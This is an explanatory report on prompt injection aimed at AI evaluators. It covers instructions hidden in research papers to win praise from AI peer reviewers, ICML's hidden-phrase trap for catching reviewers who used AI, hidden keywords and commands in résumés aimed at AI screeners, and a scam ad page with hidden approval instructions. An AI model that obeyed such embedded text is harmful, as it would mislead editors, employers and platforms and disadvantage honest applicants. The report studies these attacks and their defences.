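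Estimates of how often AI is used in peer review are rough. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference, had some help from AI, which can mean anything from corrected grammar to a complete review. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) cites a later estimate by Pangram that AI had generated up to 21% of the reviews at conferences like ICLR. Pangram's software labels text as human-written or machine-written, and it can be wrong. Some venues have also started to use AI openly. AAAI, another AI conference, introduced an AI assessment system alongside its usual process.

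In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that some researchers had hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to praise the work. The papers were on arXiv, a website where researchers post manuscripts without waiting for peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers on the site, one more than the newspaper had found. Ten contained a short command for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three gave the AI reviewer an outline of the review, listing strengths to emphasise and harmless weaknesses to mention.

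Eighteen papers is a tiny number for a site of that size, but it is a minimum, because Lin searched only for known wording and would have missed requests phrased differently. The same searches found nothing in published papers or on four other preprint sites, which mainly serve the social and life sciences. Lin suggests that the practice either hadn't spread yet or depended on skills and habits common in computer science.

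One author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers, arguing that many venues forbid reviewers to use AI, so a hidden instruction can only affect people who are breaking the rules.

Lin rejects this defence because all 18 papers contained instructions that would benefit their authors. A real trap would expose the use of a chatbot without helping the author, for example by telling the chatbot to review an entirely different paper. If the instruction worked, the author got a good review, and if someone noticed it, the author could call it a test. The defence also assumes that every reviewer who uses AI is cheating, but journals' rules varied. Of the top 100 medical journals in a 2024 survey that Lin cites, 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance.

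### Do the hidden prompts work?

In Lin's own trial, the hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer asked the chatbot for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added some of the prompts found on arXiv to papers and asked GPT-4o for a review five times. The model mentioned weaknesses even though the hidden text told it not to. It wrote positive reviews with high ratings both with and without the hidden text.

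This generosity makes many of the experiments hard to interpret. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, analysed 1,000 reviews that a wide range of models had written for ICLR 2024 papers. Very simple injections pushed acceptance as high as 100%, but many of the models favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time without them, so an injection could add less than 5 percentage points. A model that favours accepting nearly every paper is useless as a filter, whether or not anyone tries to manipulate it.

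One way to leave more room for improvement is to use papers that human reviewers rejected. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did this with rejected ICLR papers, and the AI reviewers still scored the unaltered versions above the borderline for acceptance. Some of those scores may be deserved, because the experiment used the arXiv versions, which authors often revise after criticism before posting. One reviewing system usually cut papers off before the conclusion, where the hidden text was, so a real author's attempt would have failed even without a defence. The researchers had to add the text to the model's input themselves.

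The effect on scores can also be small. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a general injected instruction to be positive raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by about 0.35, to 7.21. Repeating the instruction made little difference. The topics listed under strengths and weaknesses were almost the same with the instruction as without it.

Some of the most alarming figures measure something else. Lin mentions a success rate of 98.6% as evidence that injection can be highly effective. The number comes from Rao and colleagues, who hid instructions to include a made-up reference in the review. It shows how often the models included the reference, which is quite different from recommending a bad paper. (Lin also cites a 2024 experiment in which injected text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99, and that is a better example.)

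The same distinction matters for one of the largest experiments, reported in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes peer review as a contest between authors, reviewers and organisers, each with their own incentives and ways to exploit AI or restrain its use. To test this Author-Reviewer-Organizer framework, the researchers ran 5,600 controlled trials on ChatGPT and Gemini, using papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference. All the papers dated from before November 2022, when capable language models were not yet widely available to the public.

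ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. How well an instruction worked depended on its position in the document. Torrielli and colleagues report that the injections could reliably shift a review's tone and recommendation. But the percentages measure how often the chatbots followed the hidden instructions, which is an easier test than turning a rejection into an acceptance.

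Sahoo and colleagues studied decisions directly by having 13 models score papers on seven criteria, each worth 0 to 5 points, for a maximum of 35. A total of 16 to 20 counted as borderline, and anything higher counted as some form of acceptance.

The researchers tested the eight downloadable models on 200 documents: 125 rejected papers, 45 accepted papers, and 30 conference templates with no scientific content. They tested five commercial models on 50 documents. They tried 15 manipulations. Some disguised the command, while others presented the review as part of a different task or claimed support from experts.

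The largest effect was on Mistral Small, whose acceptance rate rose by 86.26% under one manipulation. The study's abstract describes this figure as the rate of flipped decisions, but its results table lists it as the increase in the acceptance rate. Such an increase is a net figure, so it doesn't show exactly how many rejected papers the model went on to accept.

None of the 15 manipulations changed the acceptance rate of GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5-mini, although some raised GPT-5-mini's scores by more than 1.5 points out of 35. Claude Haiku 4.5's acceptance rate changed by at most 2%, or one paper in 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result of any commercial model, at 13%. The researchers suspect that a model trained to follow complicated instructions may also follow a command disguised as a puzzle.

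Several manipulations backfired. One cut Falcon 3's acceptance rate by 33%, and claims that other experts admired the paper lowered GPT-5's scores by about one point. An author who doesn't know which model the reviewer uses therefore risks lowering the paper's score, at least with the cruder methods. Model size didn't predict vulnerability either, since Qwen 3 resisted most manipulations that worked very well on Gemma 3, a model of similar size.

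Sahoo and colleagues describe their results for commercial models as a snapshot, because companies change these models without notice. The papers they tested also came mainly from computer science. The experiments suggest that an author has a good chance of getting a model to follow a hidden instruction, but whether a bad paper will be accepted is much harder to predict. The outcome depends mostly on the model and how high its scores were without the instruction.

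### ICML hides its own instructions

The organisers of ICML 2026, one of the largest machine learning conferences, used the same weakness against careless reviewers and published the results in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The conference had two sets of rules. Policy A banned any use of language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their text. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, so all the reviewers in the stricter group had accepted the ban.

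The organisers put a hidden instruction in the PDF of every submission for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers then searched the finished reviews and found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI.

An accusation like this needs very strong evidence, and ordinary AI-text detectors don't provide it. Rao and colleagues, whose method ICML adapted, point out that a detector that relies on style will keep flagging the same people, because some people naturally write like a language model. Human style also changes as people read more machine-written text. When a conference checks tens of thousands of reviews, even a small error rate produces many false accusations.

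ICML avoided the problem of style by choosing the phrases at random. It compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. A reviewer who writes without AI has no idea which two they are, so the chance of a match depends on the draw and not on how the person writes. The list allows about 14.4 billion pairs. Suppose an honest review happens to contain ten phrases from the list. Ten phrases form 45 pairs, so the chance that the draw picked one of those pairs is

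$$\frac{45}{14.4 \text{ billion}} \approx \frac{1}{320 \text{ million}}$$

For 40,000 honest reviews of this kind, the chance of even one false match would be at most 40,000 times as large, or about 1 in 8,000. (The ten phrases and the 40,000 reviews are invented for the example.) Statisticians call the probability of at least one false accusation in the whole set the family-wise error rate. ICML calculated a rate of 1 in 10,000 for its Policy A reviews.

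The length of the list strongly affects how many honest reviewers could be wrongly flagged. Rao and colleagues also tested a version in which the model had to open its review with one of 1,200 possible phrases. An honest reviewer has up to a 1-in-1,200 chance of matching by luck, so 10,000 honest reviews could produce about eight false matches. The standard correction for so many tests would require stronger evidence than a 1-in-1,200 coincidence can provide, so it would flag nobody. Rao and colleagues designed a less conservative test for such cases, and it produced no false positives in more than 10,000 reviews.

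The calculation accounts only for coincidence. It doesn't cover, for example, a reviewer who discovers the hidden text and mentions it in the review as a warning. People therefore checked every flagged review by hand before ICML took any action.

ICML deleted all 795 reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews carried the marks. Many ICML reviewers are "reciprocal reviewers", who review other people's papers in return for having their own considered. Of the 506 people caught, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions, because of the reviewers' conduct and regardless of the papers' scientific merit. Some of these papers already had a full set of reviews.

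Other conferences have been more cautious with technical evidence. In a post on AI-generated papers and reviews, the organisers of ICLR 2026 said they would use AI-text detectors only to choose cases to examine more closely. They would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims. Their rules allowed AI as long as people disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so the main question was whether the text was sound. ICML's Policy A banned the tool itself, and a random mark is good evidence on the narrower question of whether someone used it.

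NeurIPS adopted hidden instructions later in 2026 and met more open resistance. Its reviewers may use chatbots for background research but may not upload papers to them, because that breaches confidentiality. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer objects that treating reviewers as suspects harms a system built on trust. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, calls the method a poor mechanism that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and helped to develop the method, says that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it.

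Hidden text can also lead reviewers to accuse authors wrongly, as Auer did. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which made the hidden text visible. He assumed that the authors had added it to cheat, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the accusation only after he found similar text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online. The NeurIPS committee says that when reviewers asked, it told them not to penalise the papers, but that doesn't help an author whose reviewer never asks.

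NeurIPS may not match ICML's low error rate. A human reviewer could easily write the telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes. That is harmless if the organisers draw the phrases at random from a very long list, as ICML did, but the NeurIPS committee won't discuss the details for fear of making the method less effective.

The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews at ICML, and the real number of violations was almost certainly higher. Because "all reviews" includes those under Policy B, the share among people who had promised not to use AI must be above 1%. If the models followed the instruction 80% of the time, 795 marked reviews would imply about 1,000 in which a reviewer had given the PDF to a model and kept the resulting text. Reviewers could also avoid detection by rewriting the text or removing the hidden instruction, and the method was public knowledge for almost all of the review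 period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases.

The marks show that text hidden in a PDF passed through a language model into an official review, and that the reviewer either didn't notice it or saw no reason to remove it. They don't prove that hundreds of reviewers never read the papers, since a reviewer could have read a paper closely, formed an opinion and asked a chatbot to write it up. The organisers explicitly decline to judge the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

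ICML has shown outside the laboratory that hidden text in a paper can change the reviews that models write, and a dishonest author would rely on the same method. But the organisers asked for two harmless phrases, and a model that adds a phrase on request may still refuse to praise a bad paper. If they had asked for acceptance instead, the effect on the recommendations would have depended on which models the 506 reviewers were using.

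## How many job applicants try to manipulate AI screening, and does it help them?

Zhang and colleagues worked with hireEZ, a recruitment platform, to check 196,682 real résumés for hidden text. About 1% contained hidden text that looked like an attempt to influence screening, mostly data injection. This is a much better count than Lin's for research papers, because Lin could find hidden prompts only by searching for known wording.

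### What the résumés contained

Some of the résumés came from a hireEZ product that matches applicants to jobs. The rest came from applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to store and sort applications.

| | Matching product | Tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| With hidden injections | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
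| Share of these that was data injection | 90.5% | 95.7% |

By these percentages, about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained hidden commands. An employer with 200 applicants for a job would expect about two résumés with hidden text, and usually none with a hidden command.

Applicants most often hid lists of skills. Others hid job titles and achievements, certificates, or the requirements from the job advert, copied word for word. The commands were all simple, readable sentences, and Zhang and colleagues found none of the machine-optimised text that researchers use in laboratory attacks. They suggest that keywords are popular because many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job requirements. A command may be lost in the sorting, while a hidden skill ends up in the skills field and counts towards the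 match.

Applicants were hiding keywords before employers used language models to screen résumés. The résumés from the tracking system contained hidden skills and experience as early as 2019, and Fortune (2024) describes white text on a white background as a years-old trick.

No group of applicants stands out enough for an employer to check only that group. In the matching product, people with master's degrees had a slightly higher rate of attempted manipulation than people with bachelor's degrees (1.26% versus 1.07%). Technology had the most cases, but mainly because it had the most applicants.

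The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because the detector may miss some hidden text, but about one in seven of the résumés it flagged was probably a false alarm. The figure also doesn't measure intent. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article about the study, notes that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. The count also excludes anything a reader can see, such as a lie about a previous job.

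### Is it becoming more common?

In the tracking systems, the share of résumés with hidden injections stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to around 1.0% in late 2025. The study's abstract mentions only the increase.

Kingery says the tactic is spreading quickly, with numbers up sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This appears to be the researchers' estimate for the matching product, made by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés. If the rate fell by a third while the number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Recruiters on the platform therefore had many more manipulated résumés to deal with, even though an applicant in late 2025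 was less likely to have submitted one.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. Another possibility is that AI tools let people send far more applications, so ordinary résumés multiplied faster than doctored ones. Fortune (2025) reports that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, partly because of such tools.

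### Why surveys give much higher figures

Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed over 4,100 job seekers, recruiters and hiring managers in four countries for *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025). According to Fortune (2025), 41% of the American job seekers admitted to using hidden text or instructions to get past AI filters, and over half of the rest were considering it.

The gap is hard to explain by the fact that the survey counts people and the hireEZ study counts résumés. If 41% of applicants hide text and only 1% of résumés contain any, those applicants would have to hide it in only about one of every 41 applications. Some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary tailoring, such as repeating words from the job advert. The 41% figure also looks high next to a late-2024 survey by the research firm Gartner (2025), in which 39% of 3,290 candidates said they had used AI at all when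 applying. AI use has probably grown since, but it would be odd if hidden text were already that common.

ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, says it detects hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, according to Newser's *Frustrated Job Seekers Are Trying to Manipulate AI* (2025), which cites The New York Times. Some of this may be invisible text that got into PDFs by accident. But a first check of hireEZ's résumés flagged only about 2%, even though it included accidental text. ManpowerGroup's rate may be higher because it attracts different applicants or defines hidden text more broadly.

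Greenhouse, ManpowerGroup and hireEZ all sell hiring services, so they benefit from worry about cheating. hireEZ helped run the résumé study by Zhang and colleagues and uses its detectors. But the researchers published their method and checked samples of the results by hand, so their 1% figure deserves more trust than the survey answers.

### One sentence in a pile of ten résumés

Nobody knows whether the hidden text helped any of these applicants. The hireEZ data contained no hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test manipulated résumés on live systems. Kingery quotes one of the researchers, Neil Gong, as saying these attacks would have been completely effective a few years ago, but the study contains no evidence for this.

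*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of prompt injection using invented applicants. In each round, a model read an advert for an IT support specialist with at least five years of experience, then ranked ten résumés, presented in random order, from 1 (best) to 10. All ten applicants in the equal pool had five years of experience, while the mixed pool had five applicants with five years and five with ten.

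The researchers then added a sentence to one résumé. It either praised the applicant or told the model to treat the applicant as better than everyone else, without mentioning any new qualification. The rank gain is how many places higher the applicant ranked with the sentence than without it, averaged over 100 rounds. The success rate is the share of rounds in which the applicant moved up at all.

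| Pool and manipulator | Model | Praise: places gained | Praise: success rate | Command: places gained | Command: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.16 | 86.2% | 4.09 | 85.4% |
| Equal pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 | 7.4% | 2.36 | 59.7% |
| Mixed pool, ten years' experience | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.46 | 59.2% | 1.96 | 79.0% |
| Mixed pool, five years' experience | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.04 | 41.0% | 6.50 | 93.2% |
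| Mixed pool, ten years' experience | GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 | 13.6% | 1.03 | 49.0% |
| Mixed pool, five years' experience | GPT-4o-mini | −0.04 | 6.8% | 2.64 | 45.6% |

With ten equal applicants, the expected rank is 5.5. With DeepSeek, praise moved the manipulator up an average of 4.2 places, to 1.3, out of a largest possible average gain of 4.5. The success rate was also near its maximum, which is below 100% because one applicant in ten is already first and can't move up.

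GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often obeyed commands. (Its two figures for praise in the equal pool don't fit together well. An applicant who moves up in only 7.4% of rounds and still gains 0.64 places on average must jump at least 8.6 places each time, out of a possible 9. One of the numbers may be wrong.)

The mixed pool shows whether a weaker applicant can overtake a stronger one. If an employer interviews the top five, the sixth-ranked applicant has to move up only one place for the wrong person to get an interview. Baxi and colleagues conclude that this happens occasionally, near the cut-off, but that understates the effect for DeepSeek with a command. Five applicants out of ten can't have an average rank worse than 8, so a gain of 6.5 places brought the less experienced manipulators to an average of 1.5 or better. They usually came first or second, ahead of people with twice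 their experience.

Baxi and colleagues recommend extra human review for borderline cases. This could catch an applicant who moves from sixth place to fifth, but not one who jumps from eighth to first, because that applicant is no longer borderline.

### When many applicants do it

The researchers also added the sentence to several résumés at once. With DeepSeek in the equal pool, the gain shrank steadily as more résumés included it, and approached zero once about 80% did. The gain from commands to GPT-4o-mini followed a similar pattern.

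This sounds reassuring, as if the trick would wear itself out. A simplified case suggests otherwise. Suppose that $k$ of ten equal applicants manipulate and that the trick always works. The manipulators share the top $k$ places, so their average rank is $(k+1)/2$ and their average gain is

$$5.5 - \frac{k+1}{2} = \frac{10-k}{2}$$

A lone manipulator gains 4.5 places, five manipulators gain 2.5 each, and ten gain nothing. The model is as easy to fool in each case, but more manipulators are competing for the same top places.

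Honest applicants drop to an average rank of $5.5 + k/2$. If eight applicants manipulate, the other two rank ninth and tenth. By manipulating too, either of them could improve their average rank from 9.5 to 5. In this simplified case, the gain is 4.5 places however many others already manipulate. Baxi and colleagues measured the collapse by comparing each manipulator with a pool in which nobody manipulates, but an applicant can't choose that pool. Even when manipulation is widespread and gives no advantage over other manipulators, applicants are still tempted to manipulate because honest applicants rank at the bottom.

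The collapse also depends on the employer ranking applicants against each other. If the employer uses a fixed pass mark instead, manipulators don't compete with each other, so all ten could pass.

At a rate of 1%, most employers' applicant pools are far from saturated with hidden commands. An applicant who hides a command today will usually be the only person in the pool to do so, which is the situation that produced the largest gains in the experiment.

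### Do hidden keywords work?

Baxi and colleagues say their results show how rankings can go wrong, but should not be treated as a general estimate of the effect. They tested one job, one prompt and two models, both of which now have successors. Experience was their only measure of quality, and the résumés otherwise followed the same template. When ten applicants are this similar, a model may give more weight to a boast than it would in a more varied pool.

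The experiment also tested hidden praise or commands, which real applicants rarely use. Most of the manipulated résumés at hireEZ contained hidden keywords or experience instead. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included this kind of manipulation in tests on 150 pairs of real job adverts and LinkedIn profiles. Models rated each pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and the researchers counted how often the hidden text improved the rating.

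In ten of the twelve model settings, hidden keywords improved between 6.6% and 22.5% of ratings, and invented experience improved between 16.6% and 46.2%. Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. In the other two settings, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini with very little step-by-step reasoning, hidden keywords improved 82% and 94% of ratings. With much more reasoning, they improved only 9% of GPT-5 mini's ratings. An employer who switches to a faster, cheaper setting of the same model could therefore make hidden keywords far more effective without knowing it.

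Mu and colleagues also examined 19 pairs in which three people with hiring experience all considered the candidate unsuitable. The models accepted about 5% of these candidates as at least a potential match without manipulation, and 42% with it, averaged over every type of hidden text in the study. The sample is very small because the three people chose the same rating for only 20 of the 61 pairs they read, which left few cases where anyone could confidently call an improved rating wrong.

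If ten of 1,000 applicants have hidden text in their résumés and it works a fifth of the time, two of them get a better rating than they should. That is few compared with the ordinary errors of screening. In one of the two very vulnerable settings, eight or nine of the ten would get a better rating.

These tests don't cover older software that matches keywords without a language model, where a hidden keyword list may work better. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer, said that white text does work but might account for only 10% or 15% of what separates accepted résumés from rejected ones, according to Fortune. This is an informed guess. In People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, HR director Nathalia Aryani points out that recruiters often read applications in batches and may stop when they have enough good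 candidates, in which case a better rating does little for an applicant they never reach.

### Who loses

When a manipulator moves up the ranking, other applicants move down by the same total number of places. In the equal pool with DeepSeek, a gain of 4.2 places pushed the other nine applicants down by less than half a place each on average, which few would notice. But if the employer interviews three people and the manipulator is always one of them, each honest applicant's chance of an interview falls from 30% to 22%.

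Baxi and colleagues worry most about people who already face barriers to employment and have less access to coaching or AI tools. Employers also lose when a worse candidate takes up an interview, but they at least chose the screening tool.

Rejecting everyone caught hiding text is a weak deterrent for applicants who already expect to be rejected. In an example with invented numbers, hidden text would raise a weak applicant's chance of an interview from 5% to 20%. If the employer catches and rejects half of the people who try it, that applicant still has a 10% chance, twice as good as before. A stronger applicant, whose chance would rise from 40% to 60% without detection, would drop to 30% and so has a reason not to try.

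### Fraud, or a fair answer to opaque screening?

Employers' lawyers have little sympathy for applicants who hide text. *AI Prompt Injections*, by the American law firm Mintz, treats the practice as manipulation and describes hidden skills, jobs and credentials as fabrications. It compares applicants to two lawyers whom a Brazilian court fined for hiding an instruction to the court's AI in a petition. Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job. People Matters reports that he was concerned about fairness and about what such behaviour means in a position of trust.

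Other people in recruitment put more of the blame on employers. Sarah Franklin, the chief executive of the HR software company Lattice, told Business Insider that many candidates see hiring as a "black box", which gives them a reason to experiment. Sven Wohlfahrt, an IT recruiter, calls the trick unacceptable but thinks the real problem is that people feel they need it to get noticed. Știrile ProTV's *Candidații folosesc trucuri AI în CV-uri pentru a atrage atenția recrutorilor*, a Romanian news report on his comments, describes people who apply for months without receiving even a rejection. Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) summarises a column by the executive recruiter Deepali Vyas, who goes further and argues that a hiring process that can't tell a great candidate from a well-prompted one is itself at fault.

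Gorelick (2025) reports in *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés. Applicants Are Trying to Trick It* that some hiring managers consider attempts to manipulate AI screening "a stroke of genius", while others consider them deceitful.

The complaint about opacity has some support. Only 26% of candidates in a Gartner survey trusted AI to evaluate them fairly. In the Greenhouse survey, 8% of the hiring managers who answered questions about their AI screening system admitted they didn't know what it prioritised, according to UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*. An applicant with the right experience can be rejected because the software searches for a different word for it, and will never find out why.

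But that applicant could put the missing word where everyone can see it. Hiding it mainly keeps it from the human reader. One fairly innocent reason to do this is that a long list of synonyms makes a résumé tiresome to read. That might excuse hiding skills the applicant really has, but not invented experience or a command, which contains no information about the applicant.

Greenhouse's report suggests that job seekers may see their own use of AI as "leveling the playing field", as Fortune puts it. That view is reasonable when an applicant uses AI to polish a clumsy paragraph. But hidden commands meant to raise an applicant's ranking level the field only if everybody uses them, and then nobody gains. Until then, applicants who use them take places from others who face the same opaque system and did nothing to create it.

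Automatic rejection is still not a safe response. Știrile ProTV warns that applicants caught using the trick risk immediate removal, with no explanation or feedback. Someone who downloaded a template that already contained hidden text would get no explanation either, and would probably send the same file to the next employer.

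## How are AI content moderation and ad review manipulated?

In content moderation, platforms check posts, adverts and whole accounts, and then remove them, limit how many people see them or leave them alone. When an AI evaluator does the checking, its errors can keep a harmful post online (a false pass) or take down a harmless one (a false fail). Someone selling drugs on a social network wants a false pass, so they need to write a post that buyers understand but the evaluator doesn't flag. Hiding keywords in a résumé works the other way, because the machine reads text that a human reader can't see.

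An attacker can't disguise a message completely, because the audience has to understand it, but this is a weak constraint. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) found that people recognised over 86% of harmful content that ten moderation systems flagged less than 1% of the time.

A human moderator could have caught most of that content, but moderators usually see only what the AI evaluator has flagged. Users can still report posts that the evaluator missed, as the target of an insult probably will, but a customer looking for drugs won't report a post that sells them.

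Attempts are also cheap. Unlike most job applicants, a spammer can try again within minutes, from another account if necessary, and learns the verdict by checking whether the post is still there. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of getting through, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, a spammer who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. If the platform halves $p$ to 1%, the chance drops to 63%, but 200 attempts bring it back to 87%. The formula applies only if the attempts differ, because identical posts tend to get identical verdicts. Better detection raises the spammer's costs, but it stops them only when those costs exceed what a successful post earns. Closing an account that took months to build sets the spammer back much more than blocking one post.

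Some attackers want the evaluator to wrongly fail someone else. A job applicant would benefit if a competitor were rejected, but can't edit the competitor's résumé. On a social network, however, anyone can report anyone else's post.

### How much of the reviewing people still do

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used AI for years to detect spam and abuse and paid outside moderators, from companies such as Accenture, to review posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on contractors and shift much of this work to more advanced AI over the next few years. It promised to introduce each system only after that system had consistently outperformed current methods.

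In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says people will continue to write the rules, test the AI and make the riskiest decisions. These decisions include final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts and legally required reports to law enforcement.

The Financial Times reported in June that language models had already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta wanted AI to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The half includes only cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, not the many decisions that older software already made alone. The plan also covers adverts, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. People familiar with the plan expect it to save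 billions of dollars a year, but Meta denies that cost is the reason.

Meta says its reason is quality. In the company's own tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. These figures are hard to interpret without the underlying error rates. If human reviewers got 10 decisions in 100 wrong, for example, the models would get 8.7 wrong, a modest improvement.

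The 13% is also an average, so the models could still be worse than people in some languages or on some topics. It doesn't show how well the models handle posts written to fool them. If Meta tested on real posts, the sample would have included some attempts at evasion, but most of those would have been aimed at the older systems.

Some Meta employees disagree with the company's account. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider said the models still remove harmless content or quietly hide it from other users, and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. In November, staff told the Guardian that they worked in "skeleton teams" with half or two-thirds of their former members, and that the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison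 Dupré (2026) also reports that Meta replied by repeating the 13% and 10% figures and pointing out that users can appeal.

Industry-wide figures come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users a reason when they restrict content and to file each statement of reasons in a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days and listed 43% of the decisions, about 1.6 billion, as fully automated.

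Most of these decisions are unrelated to social media. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a separate analysis of the same data, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the total, with Google Shopping alone removing hundreds of millions of product listings a month. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that the eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. That is about a sixth of the September total, though the periods differ.

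The platforms also decide which actions to label as automated. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that X, Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of solely automated moderation in their published reports, but didn't class the same kinds of action as fully automated in the database. The 43% could therefore be too low for social media. It also covers only restrictions. When a scam or a threat gets past the evaluator, the platform has no restriction to file, so the database can't show how often manipulation produces a false pass.

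### Instructions aimed at an ad reviewer

An advert often links to a web page, and the advertiser controls the text on it. If an AI ad reviewer reads that page, the advertiser can inject instructions into the text, as a student or job applicant can when an AI evaluates their writing.

In December 2025, researchers at Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden instructions for an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 described the page in *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, and believes this is the first reported real-world case of its kind.

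The researchers call the case a "bypass", but they found only an attempt. They say they know of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad checker in actual use. The page shows that a scammer thought a language model might be reviewing the advert and that trying to influence it was worth the effort. That effort is small, because a scammer can write the hidden text once and copy it to every page they run, so its presence is weak evidence that it works.

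Instructions aimed at AI systems are becoming more common on the web. Google searched an archive of public web pages and found a 32% increase in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The count includes attempts to steal data, delete files or manipulate search results, but excludes social media. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. It is unknown how many of these pages target ad reviewers.

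Advertisers can also run scams without giving the AI reviewer any instructions, and newer AI seems to help a little against these scams. Meta says one system reduced views of adverts with scams and other serious violations by 7% in a broader test.

### Getting someone else removed

In coordinated false reporting, a group of people, or one person with many accounts, reports a harmless post or account, hoping the platform will remove it. The attackers only need to influence how the platform handles the target's content, without changing the content itself.

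Whether attackers can get a post removed by mass-reporting it depends on how the platform uses reports. If each report only causes the AI evaluator to read the post again, a thousand reports will mostly produce the same verdict, since the same model tends to repeat its judgements. But the platform may treat a large number of reports as evidence of a violation, or hide a heavily reported post until someone has checked it, and then the attackers can create the evidence themselves. To protect the target, a human reviewer has to open the post rather than read only the number of complaints, and may then see at once that the complaints are false.

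Outsiders know little about which of these designs platforms use. An October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated and crowdsourced systems work or how they test them, according to Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

The same article describes wrongful restrictions during the autumn's election campaigns. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, at the height of a national day of action. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators couldn't get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense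 bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly taken the account down.

Under either explanation, the system reacted to a pattern of activity, and nobody had found anything wrong with the posts. Meta didn't blame false reports, so the case isn't evidence that they cause automated removals, but it does show what a successful campaign of false reports could achieve. Ninety minutes would have been enough for an opponent who wanted to silence the coalition that day, and a correction the next morning would have come too late.

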